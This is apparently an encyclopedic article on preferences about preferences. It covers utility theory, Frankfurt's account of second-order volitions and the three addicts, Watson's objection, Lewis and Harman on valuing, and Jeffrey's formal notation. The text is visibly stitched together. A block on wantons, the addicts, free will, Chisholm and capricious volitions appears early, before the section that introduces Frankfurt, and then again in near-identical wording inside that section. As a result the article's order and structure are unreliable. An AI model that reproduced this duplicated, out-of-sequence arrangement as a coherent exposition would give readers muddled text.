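# Preferences about preferences and utility functions about utility

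## What a preference about preferences is

A preference about preferences is a ranking whose items are preferences. The usual example is a heavy smoker who, when offered a cigarette, prefers smoking it to going without, and smokes it. But she would prefer to be a person who preferred going without. Her ranking of smoking above abstaining is a first-order preference, because it ranks ordinary actions. Her ranking of one preference above another is a second-order preference, and "higher-order" means second-order or above. In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (2025), the economist Jun Hyun Ji credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with the first formal illustration of the smoker, in 1974.

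A smoker who wishes she preferred to abstain isn't contradicting herself, because one of her rankings compares two actions and the other compares two preferences. She may also reach for the cigarette every time without any doubt. But it is puzzling that she wants the other preference. Suppose she has already counted everything that matters to her, including her lungs, and still ranks smoking first. The preference she wants would lead her to abstain, which is the outcome she ranks lower. So either she left something out of the count, or she cares about something besides outcomes, such as the sort of person she is.

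The smoker example also bears on an older dispute about whether anyone can criticise a preference. Followers of David Hume hold that we can rationally criticise a preference only if it conflicts with the person's other preferences or depends on a false belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), some of their opponents appeal to second-order preferences. Besides the smoker, examples include a spiteful man who wishes that cruelty appealed to him less and a daydreamer who wishes that she favoured things that could actually happen. In each case the criticism comes from the person who has the preference, so it is hard to dismiss as someone else's taste.

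### Preferences, domains and utility functions

Decision theorists use "preference" more narrowly than ordinary speakers do. For them, a preference belongs to an agent and compares two items, as in "this agent prefers X to Y." "Smoking is pleasant" doesn't state a preference because it doesn't compare two items. The things the agent ranks form the preference's domain, and theorists usually choose them to be mutually exclusive.

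The domain of a preference is easy to leave vague. Someone who says she would rather have a dog than a cat may mean a dog instead of a cat or, if she already has a cat, a dog as well. The smoker's second-order preference also needs a domain, which consists of the three complete rankings she could have of her two options: smoking first, abstaining first, or a tie. With a third option, such as nicotine gum, there are thirteen possible rankings. Ji notes that the number keeps rising steeply, since n options have n! strict orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), not counting rankings with ties.

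A utility function assigns a number to each item in a domain, so that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher number. Such a function can exist only if her preferences are complete (she can compare any two items) and transitive (if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z). With finitely many items, these conditions are also sufficient. With infinitely many, they may not be, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed with a counterexample in 1954. Only the order of the numbers matters, so if someone ranks three films, 1, 2 and 3 describe her ranking as well as 1, 50 and 51 do.

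Utility numbers carry more information when they also represent preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, such as an even chance of $10 or nothing. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what conditions an agent's preferences among lotteries must meet for a utility function to represent them. Their theory starts with preferences among lotteries and works back to preferences among outcomes. One might expect the reverse, since people eat apples and not probabilities, as the HET Website, a site on the history of economic thought, remarks.

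The theory has four axioms, which Abram Demski sets out on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment. In words:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she finds a first lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third.
- Continuity: if one lottery lies between a better and a worse one in her ranking, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good to her as the one in between.
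- Independence: if she mixes each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, her ranking of the two mixtures matches her ranking of the two lotteries.

An agent who obeys all four axioms ranks lotteries as if she were computing expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described by a function of a certain form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one can take utilities as basic and derive from them what to prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive the utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took preferences as basic, so the agent doesn't need to have any numbers in her head.

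The table uses an example from Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work, to illustrate how much the numbers in a utility function mean. An agent assigns utility 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. The middle column doubles those numbers and adds ten, and the last column squares them.

| | Original | Doubled, plus 10 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ice cream | 0 | 10 | 0 |
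| Vanilla | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Chocolate | 8 | 26 | 64 |
| Even chance of chocolate or nothing | 4 | 18 | 32 |
| 70% chance of chocolate, otherwise nothing | 5.6 | 21.2 | 44.8 |

With the original numbers, the agent prefers the 70% gamble to certain vanilla, and certain vanilla to the even chance. Doubling the numbers and adding ten preserves that order. Squaring them keeps chocolate above vanilla and vanilla above nothing, but it moves the even chance above certain vanilla, so the squared numbers represent an agent with different preferences.

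The reason is continuity. Some probability of chocolate makes the gamble exactly as good to her as vanilla for certain, and here that probability is 62.5%. So vanilla sits 62.5% of the way from nothing to chocolate. Her preferences fix that proportion, but a theorist may give "nothing" and "chocolate" any two numbers, provided chocolate gets the higher one, and vanilla's number then follows. Utilities are therefore unique only up to a change of zero and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. We can meaningfully say that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla, because that holds in both of the first two columns. But it is meaningless to call chocolate 1.6 times as good as vanilla, since the ratio in the middle column is 1.3.

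This already rules out one possible meaning of "a utility function about utility". Arbital cautions against treating utility as another good that the agent wants alongside ice cream, with its own diminishing returns. Her utilities already include any diminishing returns she has. If someone applies a second function to them and then takes expectations, as in the squared column, the result describes a first-order attitude to ice cream that she doesn't have, not a higher-order attitude of hers.

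### Five things called "higher-order"

Writers use "higher-order" for at least five different things, and arguments about one of them often fail for another.

The oldest kind of preference about preferences in the modern literature is the wish to have a desire, such as wanting to want vegetables. Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher who introduced the term "second-order desire" in 1971, had in mind the capacity to want to be moved by some desires and not by others. Such a desire concerns a state of mind, so behaviour may not settle whether it is satisfied. In Ji's example, a killer who has firmly decided not to kill may still wish that the urge would go away.

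The smoker does something different when she ranks whole preference orderings. She compares preferring to abstain with preferring to smoke, and she should also be able to say where she ranks being indifferent between the two. Indifference can rank above both, below both, or between them. In a group that can't decide where to have lunch, for example, a person without strong views may be the most welcome member or the most irritating.

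A person can also rank acts of choosing, which Ji studies. Each act is a pair consisting of the chosen option and the menu, which is the set of options it was chosen from. For example, an investor wants a business partner who cares about money. One candidate took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when $30 was available. The second candidate got more money, but the investor prefers the first candidate's choice. A ranking of orderings reduces to a ranking of acts of choosing if the person ranking them cares only about which option each ordering puts first. For instance, a parent may want her child to choose fruit over crisps and chocolate, but not mind how the child ranks the crisps and the chocolate.

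Another of Ji's examples shows how similar these attitudes are and how they differ. Amy finds that nobody has done the dishes. She may be upset because the dishes are dirty, which concerns the outcome, or because her husband chose not to wash them, which concerns his preference. Even if he washed them willingly every night, she might still be unhappy because she knows that he dislikes it. Only this last complaint is about his desires. The example also shows that a second-order attitude can be about someone else's preferences.

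A utility function can take someone's utility as its input. A mother's utility might rise with her son's, whatever makes him happy. The input can also be the agent's own utility. In an appendix, Ji describes an agent whose total utility is the utility of consuming an option plus a gain or loss that depends on the utility of having chosen it. A dieter who picks cake over salad enjoys the taste but loses some utility for having picked it. Such a function still scores ordinary choices, so it need not rank any preferences. It also has a problem, because the unit of each utility is arbitrary. Doubling the numbers for the act of choosing while leaving the numbers for eating cake alone makes guilt weigh more, even though the ranking by each utility alone stays the same. Whoever writes such a function has to put both utilities on a common scale, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't supply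 when applied to each ranking separately.

Finally, there are criteria for choosing criteria. A decision criterion is a rule for deciding which option to choose, or which values to hold, given one's beliefs. Someone might be offered either $30 for certain or a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. To maximise expected money, she would take the toss, which is worth $50 on average. To guard against the worst case, she would take the $30. If she decides to maximise expected money when she knows the odds and to guard against the worst case when she is guessing them, she has adopted a rule for choosing rules. She might still have no view about which desires are good to have.

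Economists also use the term "higher-order risk preferences" for traits such as prudence and temperance. These traits describe the finer shape of one ordinary utility function for money, not preferences about preferences.

### Wanting a preference for its effects

Someone can want to have a preference because of what it will bring her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the philosopher Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman. To sell more cars, he makes himself like the useless knick-knacks the manufacturer offers as extras. He then loses his job, and the dealer offers him a car with all those extras. He remembers how he acquired his taste for them and decides not to act on it.

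Millgram concludes that the salesman never had a genuine preference for the knick-knacks. On his view, a genuine preference brings commitments with it, including commitments about why one has it, and the salesman's brought none. It could have worked as a genuine preference only if he had forgotten its origin or taken on those commitments as well. But even if he never acquired the preference, he did want to have it, and he wanted it for the money.

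A smoker may want to prefer abstaining because people who prefer abstaining live longer. Her second-order preference is then a means, and her first-order preferences and beliefs may be enough to explain it. If she instead finds it degrading to be ruled by a craving, she wants that preference for its own sake. One way to tell is to ask whether she would still wish she preferred to abstain if cigarettes were harmless and free. If not, she wanted the preference only to protect her lungs and her money. Many real smokers would presumably give a mixed answer, which makes it hard to measure the second-order part alone.

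### Three tests

To assess anything called a higher-order preference or utility, we can ask whether it has a stated domain, whether there is an ordering on that domain that satisfies the axioms, and whether anything people can observe or compute bears on that ordering.

A proposal can fail to specify its domain, the set of options being compared, without anyone noticing. "She wishes she were less greedy" describes one state but not what she is comparing it with. Similarly, "the best way to make decisions" has no domain until someone lists the competing rules.

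The ordering is a stronger requirement. A bare ranking requires completeness and transitivity, while utilities with meaningful intervals require all four axioms. The familiar argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A, trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the same stamp and thirty cents less. This argument is weaker at the second order because it needs items that people can trade, and people don't trade one set of preferences for another. A defender of transitivity therefore needs another argument. One candidate is Donald Davidson's view that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means, much as it is part of what "longer than" means. Completeness looks doubtful because three options have thirteen possible orderings, counting ties,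 and few smokers have ever considered them all.

Lotteries, by contrast, carry over to preferences fairly well. A treatment that has a 40% chance of making a smoker prefer abstaining, and otherwise changes nothing, is a lottery whose prizes are preferences. If the smoker assigns 1 to preferring abstaining and 0 to preferring smoking, and finds the treatment exactly as good as a sure shift to indifference, then indifference scores 0.4. Given enough comparisons like this, all consistent with the four axioms, she would have a utility function over preferences in the strict sense.

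Most of the trouble lies in observation, though first-order preferences can be easy to observe. *Smokers' Rational Lexicographic Preferences for Cigarette Package Warnings*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes an experiment in which 97 smokers each compared twelve pairs of cigarette packages with different warnings and colours. For each pair, they chose the package whose cigarettes they thought were less risky to their health. Every participant's choices fitted an ordering that met two axioms, completeness and transitivity. The ordering was by perceived risk rather than liking, but it had a domain and the experimenters could observe it in the choices.

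How one could observe a second-order preference depends on what one takes preferences to be. Some economists, in a tradition going back to Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal, treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern in choices. Mentalists reply that a preference is a state of mind while a choice is an action, and they point to preferences over things that nobody can choose between, such as rival versions of Paradise. A mentalist can ask the smoker what she would prefer to prefer and take her answer as a report on her own mind. Someone who accepts only choices has to find a choice that reveals the second-order preference, or else treat her answer as one more piece of behaviour.

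Suppose she pays for the treatment. She may have bought it because she prefers to prefer abstaining, or because she wants to live longer and thinks it will help. Ji regards this as the basic difficulty, because in nearly every observable case the agent cares about outcomes too. He adds that, formally, a preference over acts of choosing produces the same behaviour as some first-order preference if the menu never changes, so an observer trying to tell them apart has to see what happens when the menu changes.

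Frankfurt's wantons include all animals that have desires, all very young children, and perhaps some adults. A wanton can reason carefully about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its inclinations is the strongest.

Frankfurt's best-known examples are three drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and cannot resist it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should determine what he does. He identifies himself with that desire by forming this volition, so when he gives in he can say that a force other than his own made him take the drug. The wanton addict may be torn between the same two desires, but he has no preference about which one determines what he does. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it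 faded.

Frankfurt said it would be misleading to call the wanton neutral, because that suggests he finds his two desires equally acceptable. In decision-theoretic terms, the wanton has no second-order ranking for a utility function to represent. Someone who found the two desires equally acceptable would have a complete second-order ranking with a tie, which a utility function could represent by giving both desires the same number.

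Frankfurt meant the hierarchy to explain free will. Roughly, we act freely when we are free to do what we want. By analogy, he suggested, our will is free when we are free to want what we want to want. The unwilling addict lacks this freedom and suffers for it. The wanton also lacks it but doesn't notice. The willing addict's will isn't free either, since the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But in Frankfurt's view he takes the drug freely, because he also wants the craving to move him, and he may be morally responsible for taking it.

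One attraction of this account is that it explains why anyone would want free will and why we don't credit animals with it. Frankfurt contrasted it with Roderick Chisholm's view that an act is free if the agent causes it and nothing else causes the agent to do so. Frankfurt complained that this view gives no reason to think a rabbit is less likely to perform such a miracle when it moves its leg than a man is when he moves his hand.

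For Frankfurt, a meta-value is the same kind of thing as any other desire, but it has a special position. He said in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, on any basis or none, and that they express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. That concession mattered later because it rules out the easiest explanation of why such a volition should have authority, which is that the person has thought harder about it.

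## Do desires about desires carry authority? 1971 to 2000

Suppose an observer could distinguish between the smoker's ordinary worries about her lungs and her wish to prefer abstaining. That wish would conflict with her craving, and many people feel that the wish is closer to what she stands for. Such a wish is a meta-value, a value about what to want. Between 1971 and 2000, philosophers disagreed about whether a meta-value is just another desire or has authority over the others. A desire has authority if it determines where the person stands, even when a different desire moves her to act.

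### Frankfurt's three addicts

The debate began with Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Gary Watson reprinted next to his own reply in the anthology *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt asked what makes a creature a person. Wanting to have different desires seems distinctive of humans, whereas other animals also have desires, make choices and, in some cases, seem to deliberate. Frankfurt allowed, however, that members of another species might turn out to be persons and that some humans might not be.

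Frankfurt used "will" to mean only the desire that moves someone to act. If a student intends to revise but watches television instead, her will is the desire to watch television.

Frankfurt distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting it to be one's will, meaning the desire that moves one to act. He imagined a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to feel a desire for the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he may even arrange things so that he can't. Another man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this kind of desire, that a certain desire be one's will, a second-order volition. The man must already want to concentrate, since he can't want that desire to move him if he doesn't have it, but the doctor may have no desire for the drug at all.

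Frankfurt called a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". He counted all very young children and all animals that have desires as wantons, and thought some adults might be too. A wanton can reason carefully about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its inclinations is the strongest.

Frankfurt's best-known examples are three drug addicts with the same physical addiction, none of whom can resist it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should determine what he does. He identifies himself with that desire by forming this volition, so when he gives in he can say that a force other than his own made him take the drug. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he does not care which one prevails. The willing addict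 is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

Frankfurt said it would be misleading to call the wanton neutral between his two desires, because that suggests he finds them equally acceptable. In decision-theoretic terms, someone who finds them equally acceptable has a complete second-order ranking with a tie, which a utility function could represent by giving both desires the same number. The wanton has no second-order ranking for a utility function to represent.

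Frankfurt meant the hierarchy to explain what free will is. We act freely, roughly, when we are free to do what we want. By analogy, he suggested, our will is free when we are free to want what we want to want. The unwilling addict lacks this freedom and suffers for it, while for the wanton the question of free will never arises. The willing addict's will isn't free either, since the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But in Frankfurt's view he takes the drug freely, because he also wants the craving to move him, and he may be morally responsible for taking it.

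This account is attractive partly because it explains why anyone would want free will and why we don't credit animals with it. Frankfurt contrasted it with Roderick Chisholm's view that a free act starts with something caused by the agent and not by any earlier event. Frankfurt complained that Chisholm gave no reason to think a rabbit moving its leg is less likely to perform this miracle than a man moving his hand.

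For Frankfurt, then, a meta-value is a desire like any other, but it has a special position. In a footnote he said that people may form their second-order volitions capriciously, on any basis or none, and that these volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. This rules out the easiest explanation of their authority, which is that people have thought harder about them than about their other desires.

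### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked whether someone could be a wanton about her own second-order volitions. She might have them and not care whether they prevail. He pointed out that these volitions are only desires, so adding them to a conflict just increases "the number of contenders".

The objection is a dilemma. Suppose the unwilling addict's second-order volition outranks his craving. Its authority might come from its being a desire, but the craving is also a desire, and it is the one he acts on. Or its authority might come from something else, such as a commitment or a judgement about what is worth doing. But that commitment or judgement could give the same authority directly to his first-order desire to refrain, which would make the second-order volition unnecessary.

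A desire doesn't gain authority over another desire by being about it, just as a newspaper column about a court ruling doesn't overturn the ruling. This is a problem for a defense of Frankfurt that could be offered here, that a volition outranks a craving because the volition is about the craving and not the reverse. Frankfurt also allowed volitions to be capricious, so on this defense a passing whim about which desire should win would outrank a first-order devotion of thirty years, which few people would accept.

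Watson accepted that authority comes from something other than desires about desires, which he called valuing. He explained it by contrasting David Hume with Plato. An expected-utility calculation has to start from some initial values for the outcomes. On Hume's picture, reason only does the arithmetic, while on Plato's it also assigns the initial values. Watson agreed with Plato at least that what a person judges worthwhile and what she feels drawn to have independent sources, so they can differ.

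In Watson's examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither thinks the act has even a little merit for other considerations to outweigh. Watson also compared a celibate, who sees something good in sex but more in abstinence, with a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. The celibate believes he is giving something up, while the other man believes he loses nothing. If both abstain, an observer who infers utilities from their behavior could easily miss the difference.

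Watson identified a person's values with the ends and principles she would give, in a calm and honest moment, as her definition of a good and defensible life. He admitted that few people have values this articulate. He also denied that every feeling of disapproval expresses a value. Someone with a strict upbringing may recoil from divorce even if she sees no reason to stay married. Her aversion, like hunger, is then not a judgement she has made.

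On this account, people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only rarely which of their desires should move them to act. If the unwilling addict judges that abstaining is best, the same reasons lead him to want his desire to abstain to be effective. His second-order volition is real, but its authority comes from a judgement about what to do.

Watson's discussion of appetite contains something closer to an independent meta-value. Most of us would think we had lost something if we lived on tasteless capsules and never felt hungry again. So we value having the appetite as well as satisfying it. This is a value about what to want, and it is as much a value as any other. But it is a judgement about the worth of a desire, so it doesn't support the idea that a desire gains authority by being about another desire.

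Watson defends the authority of value judgements by arguing that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others, and that if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint left. This supports the authority of her values as a whole, but not of any particular value. A person also seems able to spend an evening dancing wholeheartedly while judging that she ought to be filling in a tax return, and it would be odd to call the dancing alien to her. Both accounts also face a problem about where attitudes come from. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson observed that the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from infancy, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. He conceded in a footnote that the problem applies equally to his own view.

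### The regress of desires

If a first-order desire needs the backing of a second-order one, the second-order desire seems to need backing too. Frankfurt wrote in 1971 that this series has no theoretical limit, and that nothing stops a person from continuing it except common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue". Anyone who chooses rules for choosing rules may face a similar regress.

Frankfurt's first answer was that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively. For example, a man may want, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate. If someone asks whether he wants to want this, he can reply that the question doesn't arise, because in committing himself he decided that there was nothing further to ask. Frankfurt said that the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson thought this was either lame or an admission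 of defeat. If "decisive" only means that the person refuses to go on, the stopping point is arbitrary. If it means more, commitment is the basic notion, and people can commit themselves to courses of action without considering their desires at all.

Frankfurt tried again in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), with an analogy from arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures may check the result, and then check the check. Her decision to stop isn't arbitrary if she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Similarly, a person with a wholehearted commitment expects that further reflection wouldn't change her mind. This meets the charge of arbitrariness. But a sum has a correct answer whether or not the person adding it up is confident, whereas on Frankfurt's view nothing outside a person's own attitudes makes her commitment correct. The analogy therefore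 gives us reason to think only that her commitment is stable.

A later version, as stated in *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), requires the person to be satisfied with her higher-order desire, in the sense that she has no aversion to it at any still higher level. This is an ingenious way to stop the regress, because satisfaction is only the absence of opposition, not a further attitude that would need backing of its own. Yet someone who has never thought about her second-order desires has no aversion to them either, and she is exactly the second-level wanton that Watson described. Frankfurt tried to exclude her in *The Faintest Passion* (1992) by requiring that the absence of opposition result from the person's appreciation of her own condition. That appreciation is difficult to explain without including something like a judgement that her condition is acceptable, and Watson can then say that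 the judgement is what matters.

Some philosophers object that no desire can justify itself. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a book chapter critical of Hume's conception of the self, imagines a person whose most urgent desire, held for its own sake, is to spend his evenings howling at the moon. Having this desire doesn't make it a sensible place for him to stop evaluating himself. On this view, the standards that end the regress must be independent of what he happens to want. Frankfurt's later work moved the other way, toward caring and love. *The Reasons of Love* (2004), which Moran describes in *Harry Frankfurt, The Reasons of Love* as a grand synthesis of Frankfurt's thought, traces our reasons to what we can't help caring about.

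One can also give up the search for a top level. In a passage reproduced in the online post *Stanovich on CEV*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich describes a smoker, John, who prefers to prefer not to smoke. John may find on reflection that this second-order preference matters more to him than his preference for smoking. Stanovich calls this a third-order judgement that ratifies the second-order preference, and he expects it to push John towards a doctor or a programme for quitting. Or John may find that smoking matters more, and his wish to be different may then fade. Stanovich thinks three levels above the first is a realistic limit for most people.

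He compares the process to repairing a boat at sea, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. The sailors can replace any plank, but only while they stand on others, and they may be standing on a rotten one. A meta-value is one more plank. It can correct a craving, and other attitudes can correct it. This seems closer to how people change their minds than a hierarchy in which the highest-order attitude has authority, but it doesn't identify which attitude is really the person's own. The description of John is also flawed, because his "third-order judgement" compares the strength of a first-order preference with that of a second-order one. A true third-order preference would rank second-order preferences that he might have.

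Stanovich also argues that the struggle between levels makes a person's first-order preferences less stable and more sensitive to context, so her choices are more likely to violate the axioms of utility theory. He thinks this is one reason humans are often less rational than bees by the standard of those axioms.

### Lewis on valuing

Watson separated values from desires, which leaves a puzzle about how values move anyone to act. Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) each contributed a paper to a symposium on the problem, *Dispositional Theories of Value*. Michael Smith's paper sets out three claims that all look true: moral judgements express beliefs, someone who makes a moral judgement has some motivation to act on it, and motivation requires desire, which no belief about the world seems to guarantee. A dispositional theory tries to keep all three by analysing value as whatever people would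 be disposed to favour under suitable conditions. A judgement of value is then a belief about a possible favourable attitude.

David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, dated by its online publication) applies the idea to value in general. Lewis defines something as a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then has to explain, among other things, what valuing is and which conditions are ideal.

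He held that to value something is to desire to desire it. This definition avoids the problems of two simpler ones. Defining valuing as believing that a thing is valuable would be circular, and defining it as desiring the thing would mean that the smoker values every cigarette she craves. Under his definition, the smoker doesn't value the cigarette, because she desires it but wants not to desire it. She values abstaining, because she wants to want to abstain.

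The definition also suggests why we should stop at the second order. If valuing something is desiring to desire it, then a third-order desire is a desire to value something, which a person can have without valuing it. A man who finds opera boring, and is content to find it so, might still wish he were someone who longed to love it. We would naturally say that he wishes he had different values, but if the highest-order desire were always decisive, he would already have them.

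Lewis's ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance. To find out whether a life at sea is a value, someone should imagine it as vividly and completely as she can, including the cold and boredom, and then see whether she wants to want it. This allows for error, since she may value such a life only because she has pictured it badly. But vivid imagining might stir up the cravings it should help her assess, and Watson had warned that some desires colour a person's evaluations for as long as they last. Lewis can reply in part that vividly imagining a cigarette may make the smoker want one without making her want to want one.

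Lewis thus gives the most direct answer to whether meta-values are still values. He holds that valuing something is desiring to desire it. The dilemma doesn't threaten him in quite the way it threatens Frankfurt, since he is defining valuing and doesn't claim that second-order desires make an action free. But his definition does require that people value everything they want to want, and nothing else.

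Depression is an awkward case for Lewis. Smith quotes the philosopher Michael Stocker on people so tired or despairing that they see all the good to be won and have no desire to pursue it. A mildly depressed person wishes she cared, as Lewis would predict, but a severely depressed one may not even wish that, although she still believes her friends and her work are worth caring about. Lewis can say that they remain values, because she would want to want them under better conditions. But he also has to say that she doesn't value them now, which is harder to believe. Smith himself thinks that she still judges them worth caring about, and that her depression blocks the motivation a rational person would have.

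### Wanting a desire for a reward

In *Desired Desires* (1993), reprinted in his collection *Explaining Value* (2000), Gilbert Harman disputed the view that valuing something is the same as desiring to desire it. The trouble is that someone may want a desire only because it brings a reward. Suppose a rich eccentric will pay a woman $10,000 if a reliable brain scan finds that she craves liquorice, whether or not she eats any. She now wants to want liquorice because she values the money, but she doesn't value liquorice and may find it revolting.

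A similar example works in reverse. An insomniac values sleep, but she wants to stop wanting it because wanting it keeps her awake. By the simple definition, she doesn't value sleep.

The obvious repair is to count only desires that a person wants to have for their own sake. This deals with both women, but it is harder to apply to a case Watson mentioned in passing, in which a man wants to desire heroin because he is curious about what addiction feels like. He is interested in the craving itself, not a reward, and may still see nothing good in heroin. The reply that he wants the craving as a means to knowledge is strained, because feeling the craving and knowing what it feels like are hardly separate.

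A better repair would require the person to want the desire because she thinks its object is worth desiring. The curious man and the woman with the liquorice fail this test. The smoker may pass it, if she thinks abstaining is worthwhile. But "worth desiring" is close to what the definition was supposed to explain. If a person has to think a thing worthwhile before her desire to desire it counts as valuing, then that thought comes first, as Watson had said. This is a more serious problem for Lewis than the odd cases that lead to it.

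A. C. W. Bethel's *Wanting to Want* (1980) contains an example that is difficult for Frankfurt as well. A man wants a Porsche but wishes he didn't want such things. After thinking it over, he concludes he ought to get rid of the wish, because it is spoiling his fun. His considered judgement goes against his second-order desire and leaves the first-order one alone.

The man wants to lose his second-order desire because he would enjoy himself more without it. If the highest order always wins, we could say that this is a third-order desire and that it settles the matter, but his reason for it is an ordinary one. Lewis would presumably say that the man still doesn't value the Porsche and merely wishes he had different values. That is consistent, but it makes the man sound more troubled than he is. The simplest reading is that he had a meta-value, weighed it against his enjoyment and found that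 it wasn't worth keeping. A meta-value that enjoyment can outweigh is still a value, but it has no authority over the others.

### Self-control without second-order desires

If second-order desires had a special authority, one would expect them to be essential to self-control. The unwilling addict seems weak-willed, or worse, because he acts on his craving rather than on the desire he wants to act on. Harwood, a philosopher at San Jose State University, built a theory of weakness of will on this idea. The standard approach treats weakness of will as acting against one's better judgement. Harwood argues that it is a disposition to fail to act in accord with one's highest-order desire, and that a person can have this disposition without ever acting on it.

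Mele (1992), in *Akrasia, Self-Control, and Second-Order Desires*, argued that an action can count as self-controlled or weak-willed even if the agent has no relevant higher-order desire at the time. An ordinary case makes this plausible. A woman judges that it would be best to go for a run, feels a strong pull towards the sofa, reminds herself how good she will feel afterwards, and goes. Her judgement and both her desires are about running and resting. She may have no view about which of her desires should move her, but it would be strange to deny on that ground that she showed self-control. If she had stayed on the sofa, she would have been weak-willed simply because she thought running was better.

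Someone who sides with Harwood might answer that reminding herself was an attempt to strengthen one desire against another, so she must have wanted the first to win. Perhaps she did, but she wanted this so that she would go for the run, which she wanted to do because she thought it best. The second-order desire, if there was one, was a means to something she had already decided on.

Mele's wider complaint was that philosophers kept adding higher-order desires when they found that beliefs and desires couldn't account for freedom, personhood or valuing. He thought they needed to "branch out as well as up" and admit states of mind that aren't beliefs or desires of any order. On this view, people do have desires about their desires, and may care about them a great deal, but they can control themselves without them.

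## The first formal models, 1974 to 1984

The dispute about authority went on in ordinary prose, which often left it unclear what a person ranks when she wishes she had a different desire. From 1974, the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Sören Halldén and the economist Amartya Sen each tried to make this clear with a formal model of preferences about preferences. In Jeffrey's model a person ranks propositions, in Sen's she ranks whole orderings of outcomes, and in Halldén's she ranks the preferences she already has between pairs of things.

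### Jeffrey's connective

In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of 1954, an agent ranks acts, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. Taking an umbrella assigns "dry but encumbered" to rain and "encumbered for nothing" to sunshine. Jeffrey's *Frameworks for preference* (1974) defends a theory he had developed with Ethan Bolker, in which people instead rank propositions, which are roughly sets of possible states of nature. The agent and her acts are part of nature too, so "It rains" and "I take the umbrella" are both propositions, and she can rank either of them.

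A person's preferences are also part of the world. "She prefers smoking to abstaining" is true in some possible states and false in others, so it is a proposition, and she can rank it like any other. In Savage's theory, she could rank it only if a theorist had first included the preference in the consequences of some act.

Jeffrey set out a notation for preferences about preferences in *Preference among Preferences* (1974), which he revised for the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* in 1983. His connective "pref" joins two sentences to make a third, which can itself become part of a longer sentence built with "pref". This is how Jeffrey gets preferences of any order. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, notes that "pref" belongs to the same grammatical category as the logician C. I. Lewis's symbol for strict implication. One sentence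 strictly implies another when the first cannot be true while the second is false, and sentences built with Lewis's symbol can be nested in the same way.

Let S stand for "she smokes" and A for "she abstains". The smoker's first-order preference is:

S pref A

Her second-order preference is:

(A pref S) pref (S pref A)

The notation shows why the two are compatible. "A pref S" would contradict "S pref A" if both were true of her, but in the second formula "A pref S" is only one of the two preferences she ranks.

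Jeffrey's theory of desirability can also show how one set of values might produce both preferences. In that theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the proposition is true. Suppose the smoker thinks only three situations are possible and gives them these numbers:

| Situation | Probability | Desirability |
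|---|---|---|
| She prefers smoking and smokes | 0.90 | 5 |
| She prefers smoking but abstains | 0.09 | 1 |
| She prefers abstaining and abstains | 0.01 | 8 |

Smoking happens only in the top row, so its desirability is 5. Abstaining happens in the other two rows and is nine times as likely with a craving as without one, so its desirability is (0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 8) ÷ 0.10, or 1.7. She therefore prefers smoking. Preferring abstaining happens only in the bottom row, so its desirability is 8. Preferring smoking happens in the top two rows, and its desirability is about 4.6. She therefore prefers to prefer abstaining. She would expect a miserable day if she learned that she would abstain tomorrow, but a good one if she learned that she would prefer abstaining.

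The second-order preference in the example has no special standing, because it is calculated from the same numbers and by the same rule as the first-order one. Jeffrey's model thus answers the question that Frankfurt and Watson disputed by treating a preference about preferences as an ordinary preference with an unusual subject. According to a later argument, a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If the argument succeeds, the smoker in the table is not minimally rational.

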